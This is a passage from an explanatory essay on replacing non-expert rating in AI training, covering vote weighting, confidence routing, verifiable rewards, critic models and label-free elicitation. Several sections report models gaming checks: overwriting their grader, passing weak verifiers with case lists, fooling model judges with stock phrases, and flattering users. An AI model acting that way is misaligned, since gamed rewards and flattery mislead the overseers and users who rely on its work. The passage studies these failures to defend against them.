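The result also depends on the other rewards in use. A domain's ratings may start to do harm only when another change weakens the main reward that had been offsetting their bias. OpenAI had tested its changes to GPT-4o individually and found nothing wrong, so a developer should repeat the test on the exact combination it plans to release.

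## Dividing the rating work between people and models

After a model passes the judging crossover, its less accurate raters can still catch some of its mistakes. Their judgments improve overall accuracy if the developer can tell when to believe them, either by weighing the raters' and the model's votes on every item or by sending the raters only the items that the model probably gets wrong.

### Weighing the votes

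Suppose that a model judges statements with 90% accuracy, two raters judge them with 70% accuracy each, and all three make independent mistakes. A simple majority is right when

- all three are right (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 44.1%),
- the model and exactly one rater are right (0.9 × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 37.8%), or
- both raters are right and the model is wrong (0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 4.9%).

That adds up to 86.8%, which is worse than the model alone. The two raters overrule a correct model on 8.1% of statements and a mistaken one on only 4.9%.

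The solution is to give better judges more weight. According to *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013), Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that the best weight for a judge with accuracy p is the log-odds of being right:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The model's weight is ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20 and each rater's is ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. Two raters have a combined weight of 1.69, so they cannot outvote the model, and accuracy stays at 90%. A third rater brings their combined weight to 2.54, enough to overrule the model when all three oppose it. They overrule it correctly on 3.4% of statements (0.1 × 0.7³) and wrongly on 2.4% (0.9 × 0.3³), which raises accuracy to 91%. Five such raters would raise it to 92.5%. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), which applies the same rule to groups of language models, proves that a simple majority is best when all the voters are equally accurate.

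This calculation assumes that true and false statements are equally common, that judges are equally accurate on both, and that the developer knows each judge's accuracy. If the three raters are 60% accurate but the developer weights them as if they were 70% accurate, the vote is right only 86.4% of the time.

The assumption of independent mistakes matters even more. If the three raters always make the same mistakes, they always agree, so the vote always follows them and its accuracy falls to 70%. Hiring more people wouldn't help. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* describes elections with this problem, in which the chance of the right result is the same however many people vote.

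### Sending the doubtful items to people

The model's weight should also vary from item to item. If the model is 60% sure of a verdict, and that figure is reliable, its weight on that item is only 0.41, less than that of a single rater who is 70% accurate. *Confidence-based routing* is a simpler way to use the model's confidence: the model's verdict stands when its confidence is above a threshold, and people decide the rest. This is cheaper than a vote because people rate only some of the items.

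Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested routing in their October 2025 fact-checking study. Their fact-checker was Gemini 1.5 Pro with further training. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained whether each claim was accurate and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left about 33 on average. They took the majority verdict as the final one and used the share of outputs that agreed with it, from 0.5 to 1, as the confidence.

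Without help from the AI, 475 crowdworkers judged the same 1,918 sentences, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. The table compares their majority vote with the fact-checker. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 with AI confidence of 0.62 or lower | The other 1,638 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters, majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% | 82% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% | 60.5% | 92% |

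Sentences that confused the fact-checker were somewhat harder for people too, but people's accuracy dropped by about 11 points and the fact-checker's by about 32. Routing takes advantage of that difference. The fact-checker was right on about 1,682 sentences overall, including about 169 of the 280 doubtful ones. People were right on about 200 of those 280. Replacing its verdicts with theirs gives

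(1,682 − 169 + 200) / 1,918 = 89.3%,

a gain of 1.6 points over the fact-checker alone. People had to rate only 15% of the sentences to achieve this.

### Showing raters the model's work

The fact-checker's research might still help the people who judge the doubtful sentences. But its verdicts on those sentences are wrong about 40% of the time, so raters who trust it too much could do worse than they would alone. Jain and colleagues recruited ten new groups of about 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and each of the others saw a different selection from the fact-checker's output: its search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, judgments and confidence. One of these groups saw two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate.

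These are the individual raters' results on the 280 doubtful sentences for three of the groups. The 45% figure is calculated from the others in its row.

| Shown to raters | All 280 | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and judgments | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

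Raters who saw the reasoning and judgments did very well when the fact-checker was right, but they also accepted its mistakes, which is called *over-reliance*. Over-reliance also appeared when raters saw a judgment with a confidence score and no reasoning. A judgment alone did not clearly cause it. Search results alone and the debate neither helped nor misled people much, possibly because raters ignored them. The debate was twice as long as the next longest form of help.

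Of the nine kinds of help tested, only evidence clearly raised accuracy on the 280 sentences (p = 0.023). But even if none of them worked, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one result that strong.

The researchers then collected more ratings from people who saw the evidence, enough for a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, and using the majority's ratings for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. However, the researchers compared these raters with the unaided raters from the first experiment, and some of them had practised the task since then.

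A later wave of experiments suggests that practice improved raters' accuracy. Individual unaided raters from the same pool judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first experiment. On the doubtful sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time. Showing them evidence made no significant difference, and showing them the fact-checker's full output, including its confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. With routing, overall accuracy was 90.3% when raters were unaided, 90.5% when they saw evidence and 88.9% when they saw the full output. A developer may therefore gain more from letting raters practise than from building them an assistant.

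Paying for accuracy did not prevent over-reliance either. In a separate test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. When the fact-checker was wrong, raters who saw its reasoning and judgments still did worse than unaided raters.

### Weak points of the fact-checking result

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave one of the best results on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which makes the gain look somewhat larger than it would be on new sentences. It is more certain that some gain exists, because a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the fact-checker alone, and 0.62 still worked with the later wave of ratings, though those ratings were of the same sentences.

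The answer key also came from human raters. For each sentence, it used the majority verdict of three people trained in fact-checking, who may have shared misconceptions with the crowdworkers. People led the fact-checker by about 30 sentences out of 280. Each key error that wrongly favours people over the fact-checker adds two to that lead, so about 15 such errors would account for all of it. A blind audit of the disputed sentences would be a good way to check for these errors.

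Routing also can't correct the model's confident mistakes. The fact-checker was wrong on about 236 sentences, and about 125 of those were above the confidence threshold, so people didn't rate them.

Routing works only if the model is less confident on the items it gets wrong. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A *calibrated* model is right on, for example, 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence. A fact-checker that was right 87.7% of the time and reported 87.7% confidence for every sentence would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which sentences to send to people.

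### Routing on other tasks

Later studies found much smaller gains or none. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used questions on science, long documents, facts and deception. They chose their thresholds on 40% of the items and tested them on the other 952. GPT-5-mini alone was right on 68.9% of the test items, the raters' majority on 49.9%, and the best routing method on 69.3%. The gain of 0.4 points over the model alone is about four items, which could easily be chance.

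GPT-5-mini was much more accurate than people overall, and people were right where it was wrong on only 8.9% of items. Its confidence was also a poor guide to its accuracy, and on three datasets about deception it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Even on the 122 test items where the model was least confident, the raters' majority scored 35.2% and the model 37.7%, so sending all of those items to people would have lowered accuracy slightly.

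In the study by Shi and colleagues, people and the model were about equally accurate, so there was more to gain from dividing the work. Choosing the correct answer whenever either side had it would have raised accuracy from Claude Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of rater, and for each kept the routing rule that did best on the test data. These rules were still 0.3 points less accurate, on average, than using the better source for every item. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a correct answer than for an incorrect one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, but this wasn't enough to identify the items on which people should overrule it.

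Confidence may be least informative when people and the model disagree, which is the only time the choice between them changes the verdict. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, paired 23 experts with 16 AI agents in a quiz competition. The teams did better than people or AI alone, but when people and AI disagreed, the models' reported confidence was almost useless for telling who was right.

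People could also correct the model on fewer items when it helped them. Some of Shi and colleagues' raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and without confidence scores. On items that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, raters without this help were right 36.7% of the time, and raters with it were right 20.6% of the time. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items, so the share of all items on which people could correct it fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%. Raters' overall accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, because those with help did better on items that Sonnet got right. Shi and colleagues did not assign raters to the two groups at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop.

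Preference labels for reward models offer some more encouraging evidence. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports agreement rates of 75% for labels from models alone, 81% for people without AI tools and 87% for models with human curation. On a second measure, the rates were 63%, 76% and 77%, so the combination barely improved on people alone. High agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, especially if curators tend to accept the model's suggestions.

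### Confirmation bias

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied whether people who know a model's answer can still check it properly. Their questions covered law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, so most participants had little relevant knowledge. Each question had two possible answers, and the model answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

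In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each after talking to GPT-3.5. They were right 71% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone. Showing them arguments for both answers did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, though it seemed to help when the model was wrong.

The second study gave people much more time and access to the web. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer and then did about 20 minutes of online research. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. A bonus of $15 for each correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any of its claims. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to research, written by GPT-4, but this did not improve their accuracy.

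Participants were right about 74% of the time with GPT-4's answer alone and 73% with the list as well. A separate group of ten people who did the research without AI also scored 73%, but combining their judgments could improve accuracy more. If three unaided researchers made independent mistakes, their majority would be right 82% of the time, while three people who had all adopted GPT-4's answers would stay at 75%. Real researchers probably share some mistakes because they find the same web pages, so the benefit would be smaller.

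These results also cast doubt on the early sandwiching experiment at Anthropic, in which people with a chatbot did better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that on exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. Participants in the experiment may have done well mainly by answering the questions they already knew and accepting the chatbot's answers to the rest. That strategy would stop working once the model could answer every question its raters could.

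A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, summarised by Recchia and colleagues, covered 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better, as it is after a judging crossover.

### When to stop routing, or reverse it

Routing a group of items to people changes overall accuracy by

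(share of items routed) × (raters' accuracy − model's accuracy on those items).

A developer should stop routing items to people when they are no longer more accurate than the model on those items, or when the gain no longer justifies the cost. Suppose a newer fact-checking model gives low-confidence ratings to only 3% of sentences, and people are five percentage points more accurate on those. Routing them to people then adds only 0.15 points to overall accuracy. The developer should measure the accuracy of both people and the model on new items at each release, because the raters may have improved along with the model.

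To detect whether raters have started to repeat the model's mistakes, the developer should track their accuracy on items the model gets wrong. Overall accuracy can't reveal this problem, because raters who copy a mostly correct model become more accurate overall. If raters are repeating the model's mistakes, the developer should first hide its judgments and have people rate the items unaided. It makes sense to stop routing items to people only if the unaided raters are still no more accurate than the model.

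In some domains, the developer should send people items that the model is confident about and leave the model some that it is unsure about. Xu and colleagues noticed, for example, that people were good at spotting manipulation in conversations, while the model was better at spotting technical threats. Shi and colleagues turned such patterns into instructions for a language model that decided where to send each question. This method scored about five points higher than the AI alone on one set of questions about deception, but about seven points lower on questions about different cultures and about one point lower on average across eight datasets. A pattern that seems convincing in one domain should therefore be tested again before it is used in another.

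People should decide by default when they are better than the model on nearly all items. In the same study, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, answered 7.9% of one set of factual questions correctly, while the raters' majority answer was correct for 80.4%. On those questions, the tested routing methods could at best match the raters.

However the developer divides the items, people should also rate a random sample of those the model would normally decide alone, and independent experts should settle disagreements between people and the model. Without that sample, the developer cannot find the model's confident mistakes or notice that people have become better than the model at judging some kind of item.

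## What can replace non-expert feedback

Dividing the work makes sense only while non-expert raters still beat the model on part of it. Once they don't, or once a test shows that training goes better without their ratings, the developer needs another source of feedback. The options are experts, programs that check answers, models that criticise or grade answers, and labels the model produces for itself.

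### Hiring experts

In September 2025, xAI laid off at least 500 "generalist AI tutors" from the team that labels training data for its chatbot Grok, according to a Business Insider report cited in Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds* (2025). xAI responded by pointing to a public post about its plan to increase its team of specialist tutors tenfold. Pavithran's *Elon Musk’s xAI cuts 500 jobs in Grok shake-up* adds that the company had first tested its staff on subjects including coding, finance and medicine.

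xAI went on to recruit accountants, scientists and even comedians. On 3 June 2026, Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported that it had paused this hiring. The pause doesn't look like a retreat from experts. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’*, a second-hand account, blames recruiters who could not keep up with the applications. Six days after the first report, Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) still put hundreds of experts on the team.

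This change of practice at one company does not prove that Grok had surpassed its generalist raters. The tests measured what the staff knew, and none of the coverage mentions a comparison between the generalists' ratings and Grok's own judgments. Some of the generalists' work, such as annotating videos, had little to do with judging expert answers. xAI also had a commercial motive, since it wanted Grok to appeal to more kinds of users.

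Whether experts are worth their higher pay depends on the kind of mistake non-experts make. Suppose that non-experts pick the better of two answers 65% of the time and experts 80%. By Im and Li's formula for random errors, one expert rating is then worth about four non-expert ones (11.1 / 2.8). Paying experts ten times as much would therefore waste money, unless the non-experts share a misconception.

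Experts fail as a substitute when they disagree about the standard, as the three psychiatrists did, and when the model passes them too.

### Rewards that a program can check

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the rater with a program. The program compares the model's final answer with a recorded one, runs the model's code against tests, or sends a proof to a proof checker, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. In a common version, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and each answer gets the score

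(reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If two of eight answers pass, those two score +1.73 each and the other six score −0.58 each. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

An answer's score doesn't depend on why it passed. If a wrong answer is the only one of eight to pass the checker, it scores +2.65, the strongest reinforcement possible in a group of eight.

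Gupta and Joshi describe a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, that improved from 4.82% to 75.85% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. But a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on the same test when researchers assigned rewards at random, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. That model could also reconstruct more than half of the test problems from the first 60% of their text, so it had probably seen them before. Much of the gain on this test may therefore come from what the model already knew. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains, which is better evidence that models learn something from the checking itself.

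Formal proofs can serve as rewards too. In one set of experiments, a model's most common answer to a problem earned a reward only if a proof in Lean confirmed it. One of the three models trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when the true answers were used as the reward.

Checkers make mistakes, and different kinds tend to err in different directions. These examples come from Gupta and Joshi's review:

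| Checker | Usual mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the final answer | Rejects right answers | 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were right |
| Running program tests | Accepts wrong programs | An automated attacker found a wrong fix that passed on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks |
| Asking a model to judge | Accepts wrong answers | One judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones |

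Rejecting right answers mostly slows training down. Accepting wrong ones is more dangerous, because the model may learn to produce them.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) found this in puzzles that ask for a general rule, such as that trains carrying red cars go east. The checker tested only whether the output sorted the given trains correctly. Models trained with RLVR, including GPT-5, often listed the trains one by one instead of finding a rule, and these answers passed. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which had no such training, did not do this. Those models differ in other ways too, but reward and true performance also diverged when a model was trained against the weak checker. They no longer diverged with a stricter checker, which required the rule to work on an equivalent puzzle with different names.

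A model that can edit its grader may game it instead of solving the problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a small model, Phi-4-mini, that could overwrite the program grading its code. It ended up gaming the grader in 99.9% of attempts while solving 1.2% of the problems.

Two papers from November 2026 examine which checker mistakes lead models to game the checker. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* uses a task with exact rewards for both a decision and the reasons behind it, then damages the checker in seven ways, one stage at a time. Training against a checker that was too easily satisfied lowered the true reward in every replication, though not always significantly, and a lenient checker of a different design did more damage. *Wrong the Same Way* keeps the rate of false approvals fixed and varies how many problems share the same wrong answer that the checker accepts. Sharing could either reduce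 or increase gaming, so a developer can't predict the damage from the false approval rate alone.

The obvious precaution is to look for loopholes in the checker before the model can exploit them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends searching automatically for wrong answers that pass, running a lenient and a strict version of the checker side by side, and inspecting the cases where they differ. This takes little compute compared with a training run, and I expect it to catch the crude loopholes first.

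### Models as critics and judges

Most domains have no such program, but a critic model can point out problems that people might miss while leaving the verdict to them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes the best-known early example, OpenAI's CriticGPT, which commented on code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, described them, and then ranked several critiques. Because they knew where the bugs were, they could tell which critiques had found one and which merely sounded thorough. OpenAI then trained the critic on these rankings with ordinary RLHF.

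On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique, yet they caught far fewer of the hidden bugs than the model did. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to the humans' shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their domain knowledge.

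OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. Where the critic raised a problem, a second contractor read its critique and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. When contractors re-rated answers called flawless without seeing a critique, they marked down only 6%. This comparison slightly overstates the critic's usefulness, because the 24% covers only answers it had criticized, and some contractors may have believed a false criticism.

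That risk was real, since CriticGPT invented bugs more often than people did. OpenAI could adjust this by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length weight × number of passages criticised.

With a larger weight, the critic found more real bugs and more imaginary ones. Contractors who edited the critic's output caught about as many problems as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. OpenAI did not test whether ratings made with the critic's help train a better model, which would have been expensive. McAleese and colleagues warn that a critic could introduce consistent biases, which do the most harm in training.

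Later systems often replace the human rater with a model and use its verdict as the reward. Gupta and Joshi's review shows that these judges can be easy to fool. Answers consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase raised the average false approval rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B as a judge and 14.6% for GPT-4o. In one training run against a vulnerable judge, 94.26% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, retraining a judge on the tricks that fooled it prevented all eight collapses, but a fresh search found new tricks that worked 8.75% to 31% of the time.

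A more accurate judge helps to some extent. In one comparison, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. These thresholds probably don't apply in other domains.

Developers can also give the judge a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer. When a weak judge graded medical answers during training, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not actually meet rose from 39% to 65%. This share did not rise with a strong judge. Even so, on 78.4% of prompts, judges working without the rubric preferred the answer from the model before training. The strong judge applied the criteria properly, but they left out too much of what makes an answer good.

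### The model's own labels

A model that has read most of the internet has presumably learned something about what a correct or helpful answer looks like. *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM) is meant to draw this out without human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) applies it mainly to *base models*, which have been trained only to continue text.

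ICM looks for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together. Suppose the items are "honesty is more harmless than lying", "writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests", and the reverse of each. A model that sees the first statement labelled true will find it likely that the second is true as well, because both labels fit one concept of harmlessness. Labels that follow no concept are harder to predict from one another. The score for a whole set of labels is

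U = α × P − I.

P is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to each item's label, given all the other items and their labels. I counts contradictions, such as A beating B and B also beating A. Without I, the search could score well by labelling everything true, because identical labels are very predictable. The weight α starts at 50, so a contradictory pair lowers the score about as much as a 4% fall in the probability of one label. That small penalty may be why the method also repairs contradictions directly.

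Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up:

1. Give random labels to a few items, typically eight.
2. Pick another item, or one that already has a label, and give it the label the model finds most likely in view of the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labelling the pair and keep the one with the best score.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount D, keep it with probability e^(−D/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 10 and gradually drops.
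5. Repeat from step 2.

Step 4 lets the search recover from a poor start. A change that lowers U by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at first, but only about 2% after 1,000 steps. The developer can then train the model on the finished labels.

Wen and colleagues compared the results with those from other labels, using Llama models:

| Source of the labels | School mathematics | Common misconceptions | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Author's gender |
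|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 78.1% | 92.0% | – | 80.5% |
| Crowdworkers | – | – | 65.5% | – |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% | 77.0% |
| ICM | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% | 79.7% |

The last column comes from a task chosen because models are much better at it than people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to pick the man's. Five human annotators were right on 60% of test pairs, and ICM reached about 80% without using any of their labels. A developer who had relied on the human labels would have failed to elicit most of the model's ability at this task.

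ICM's lead over crowdworkers on helpfulness means less than it seems. Each training item had one crowdworker's label, while each test label was the majority vote of four human labels. ICM may have come closer to the majority by avoiding individual raters' mistakes, which would not help with mistakes that most people share.

### From benchmarks to an assistant

Wen and colleagues also used a faster version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They labelled 5,000 pairs of answers with this method, trained a reward model on those labels, and used the reward model to train the assistant with reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with a reward model based on production-quality human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

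The scores came from a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, not from people or an answer key, so the result depends on how reliable that model is. ICM did less well in a separate test where both reward models learned from 5,000 pairs. The human-supervised one was more accurate on average for Claude 4 Sonnet, though not for the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku. On two difficult sets of questions, the human labels brought Sonnet's accuracy to 66% while most of the other reward models were close to guessing, so good human labels still taught the stronger model something it could not find by itself.

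Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, raise further doubts about the benchmark results:

- Much simpler methods did almost as well. Feeding the model's own guesses back to it as examples, while removing contradictions, recovered 83% to 100% of the gap between giving no examples and giving correctly labelled ones.
- On the gender task, the untrained model already scored about 75% rather than the original 65%, perhaps because the original prompts ended in a stray space. That leaves much less for ICM to add, although the model is still well ahead of people.
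- On the misconceptions task, the rule for spotting contradictions used the answer key, so some of the answers leaked into a method that was supposed to do without them.
- With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, correct labels improved accuracy by around ten points, and the simple label-free methods improved little or not at all. The researchers did not test ICM itself at that size.

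They also had trouble reproducing ICM. In one attempt, the labels reached about 75% accuracy and then fell to 46% before the method had finished 256 items. Without an answer key, a developer would not know when to stop.

### Concepts the model does not hold

ICM can only find a concept that the model already has and treats as important. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a user who likes poems about the sun, and built pairs of poems in which only one mentioned it. ICM did no better than chance at picking the user's favourite, because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. Learning this preference required asking the user.

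A more worrying failure occurs when the model has the right concept but another stands out more. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested several label-free methods, including the simple one that had nearly matched ICM. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two mathematics solutions, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. They were also about as confident on political opinions, which have no correct answer, as on arithmetic.

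Canavan and colleagues also tried training on easy questions with known answers, hoping the skill would carry over to hard ones. With the larger of two models, this was the best way to recognise malicious computer commands when nearly all the training examples were harmless. It did poorly with the smaller model, and no method was reliable across all the tests. In practice, the failures would also go unnoticed, because people use these methods when they have no answer key. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, applies ICM to moral judgments, where it would be especially hard to notice that the method had found the wrong concept.

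Other methods reward a model during training for agreeing with itself. The model answers a problem many times, and answers that match the most common one earn a reward. This works surprisingly well at first. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which only 37% of the majority answers were right but 92% of the rewards were correct, because wrong answers were so scattered that few matched even a wrong majority. As training makes the model more consistent, more of its wrong answers match each other and earn rewards. In another run, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the average reward kept rising.

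*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) concludes that every method of this kind amplifies the model's existing tendencies and eventually collapses, whatever the settings. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces the collapse to changes that spread across problems. Removing the shared component prevented collapse, and adding it back caused collapse. A little outside information can also help. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, obtaining correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted the problems, but not when they picked them at random.

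### Choosing a substitute for one domain

The choice depends mostly on whether a program can check the answers and whether experts agree about them.

| | Experts mostly agree | Experts mostly disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **A program can check the answer** | Use the program, and have experts audit a sample of what it accepts | Use the program for the part it can settle, and write down a policy for the rest |
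| **No program can check it** | Use expert ratings, with a critic if a blind trial shows that it helps | Decide what the standard is before paying for more ratings |

If no program can check the answers and the model judges them better than the experts do, a model judge or the model's own labels may be the only feedback left. The developer should start with a small set of items whose correct answers are known from another source, such as later events, and keep them out of training. Without such a set, it would be safer to leave the domain out of this stage of training.

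A developer could make the change like this:

1. Separate questions of fact from questions of preference. Non-experts stop rating whether an answer is correct, but continue to report what they wanted, whether they understood the answer and whether it met their need.
2. Pick a substitute for the factual part from the table.
3. Try to fool it. Submit empty answers, stock phrases and known errors, and compare its verdicts with those of a stricter version.
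4. Run the test for harm with three groups of models: one trained with the old ratings, one with the substitute and one with neither.
5. Adopt the substitute only if it beats both alternatives, and repeat the test when the model or the other rewards change.

In the invented example about medicines, a program could look up known interactions in a database, and pharmacists could rate answers about combinations the database doesn't cover. Members of the public would no longer judge whether the advice was safe, but they could still say what they would do after reading it, which would reveal answers that were accurate but easy to misread.

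Preference ratings also need some care, since users of GPT-4o presumably liked being flattered. Asking users a week later whether an answer met their need might give a different result from an immediate thumbs-up. Preference ratings should not be able to outweigh a factual error.

During training, the developer needs checks that are independent of the substitute. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's mistakes on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, because those outputs change. Experts can audit random samples of accepted and rejected answers. If they find no errors among 300 accepted answers, the developer can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of accepted answers are wrong. Finding rare but dangerous errors requires a separate, targeted sample. A small group of non-experts should also keep rating some answers for comparison, but their factual ratings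 should not be used for training.

The developer should decide in advance what would count as failure. There is good reason to stop the run if the reward keeps rising while scores on the held-out questions stall or fall, if false approvals clearly increase, or if the model's style suddenly changes in a way the checker rewards. The developer can then return to the last version of the model that passed the checks and repair the substitute. It should bring back the non-experts' factual ratings only if a new test shows that they improve the current model. If they don't, the developer should use neither signal in that domain until a better one is available.
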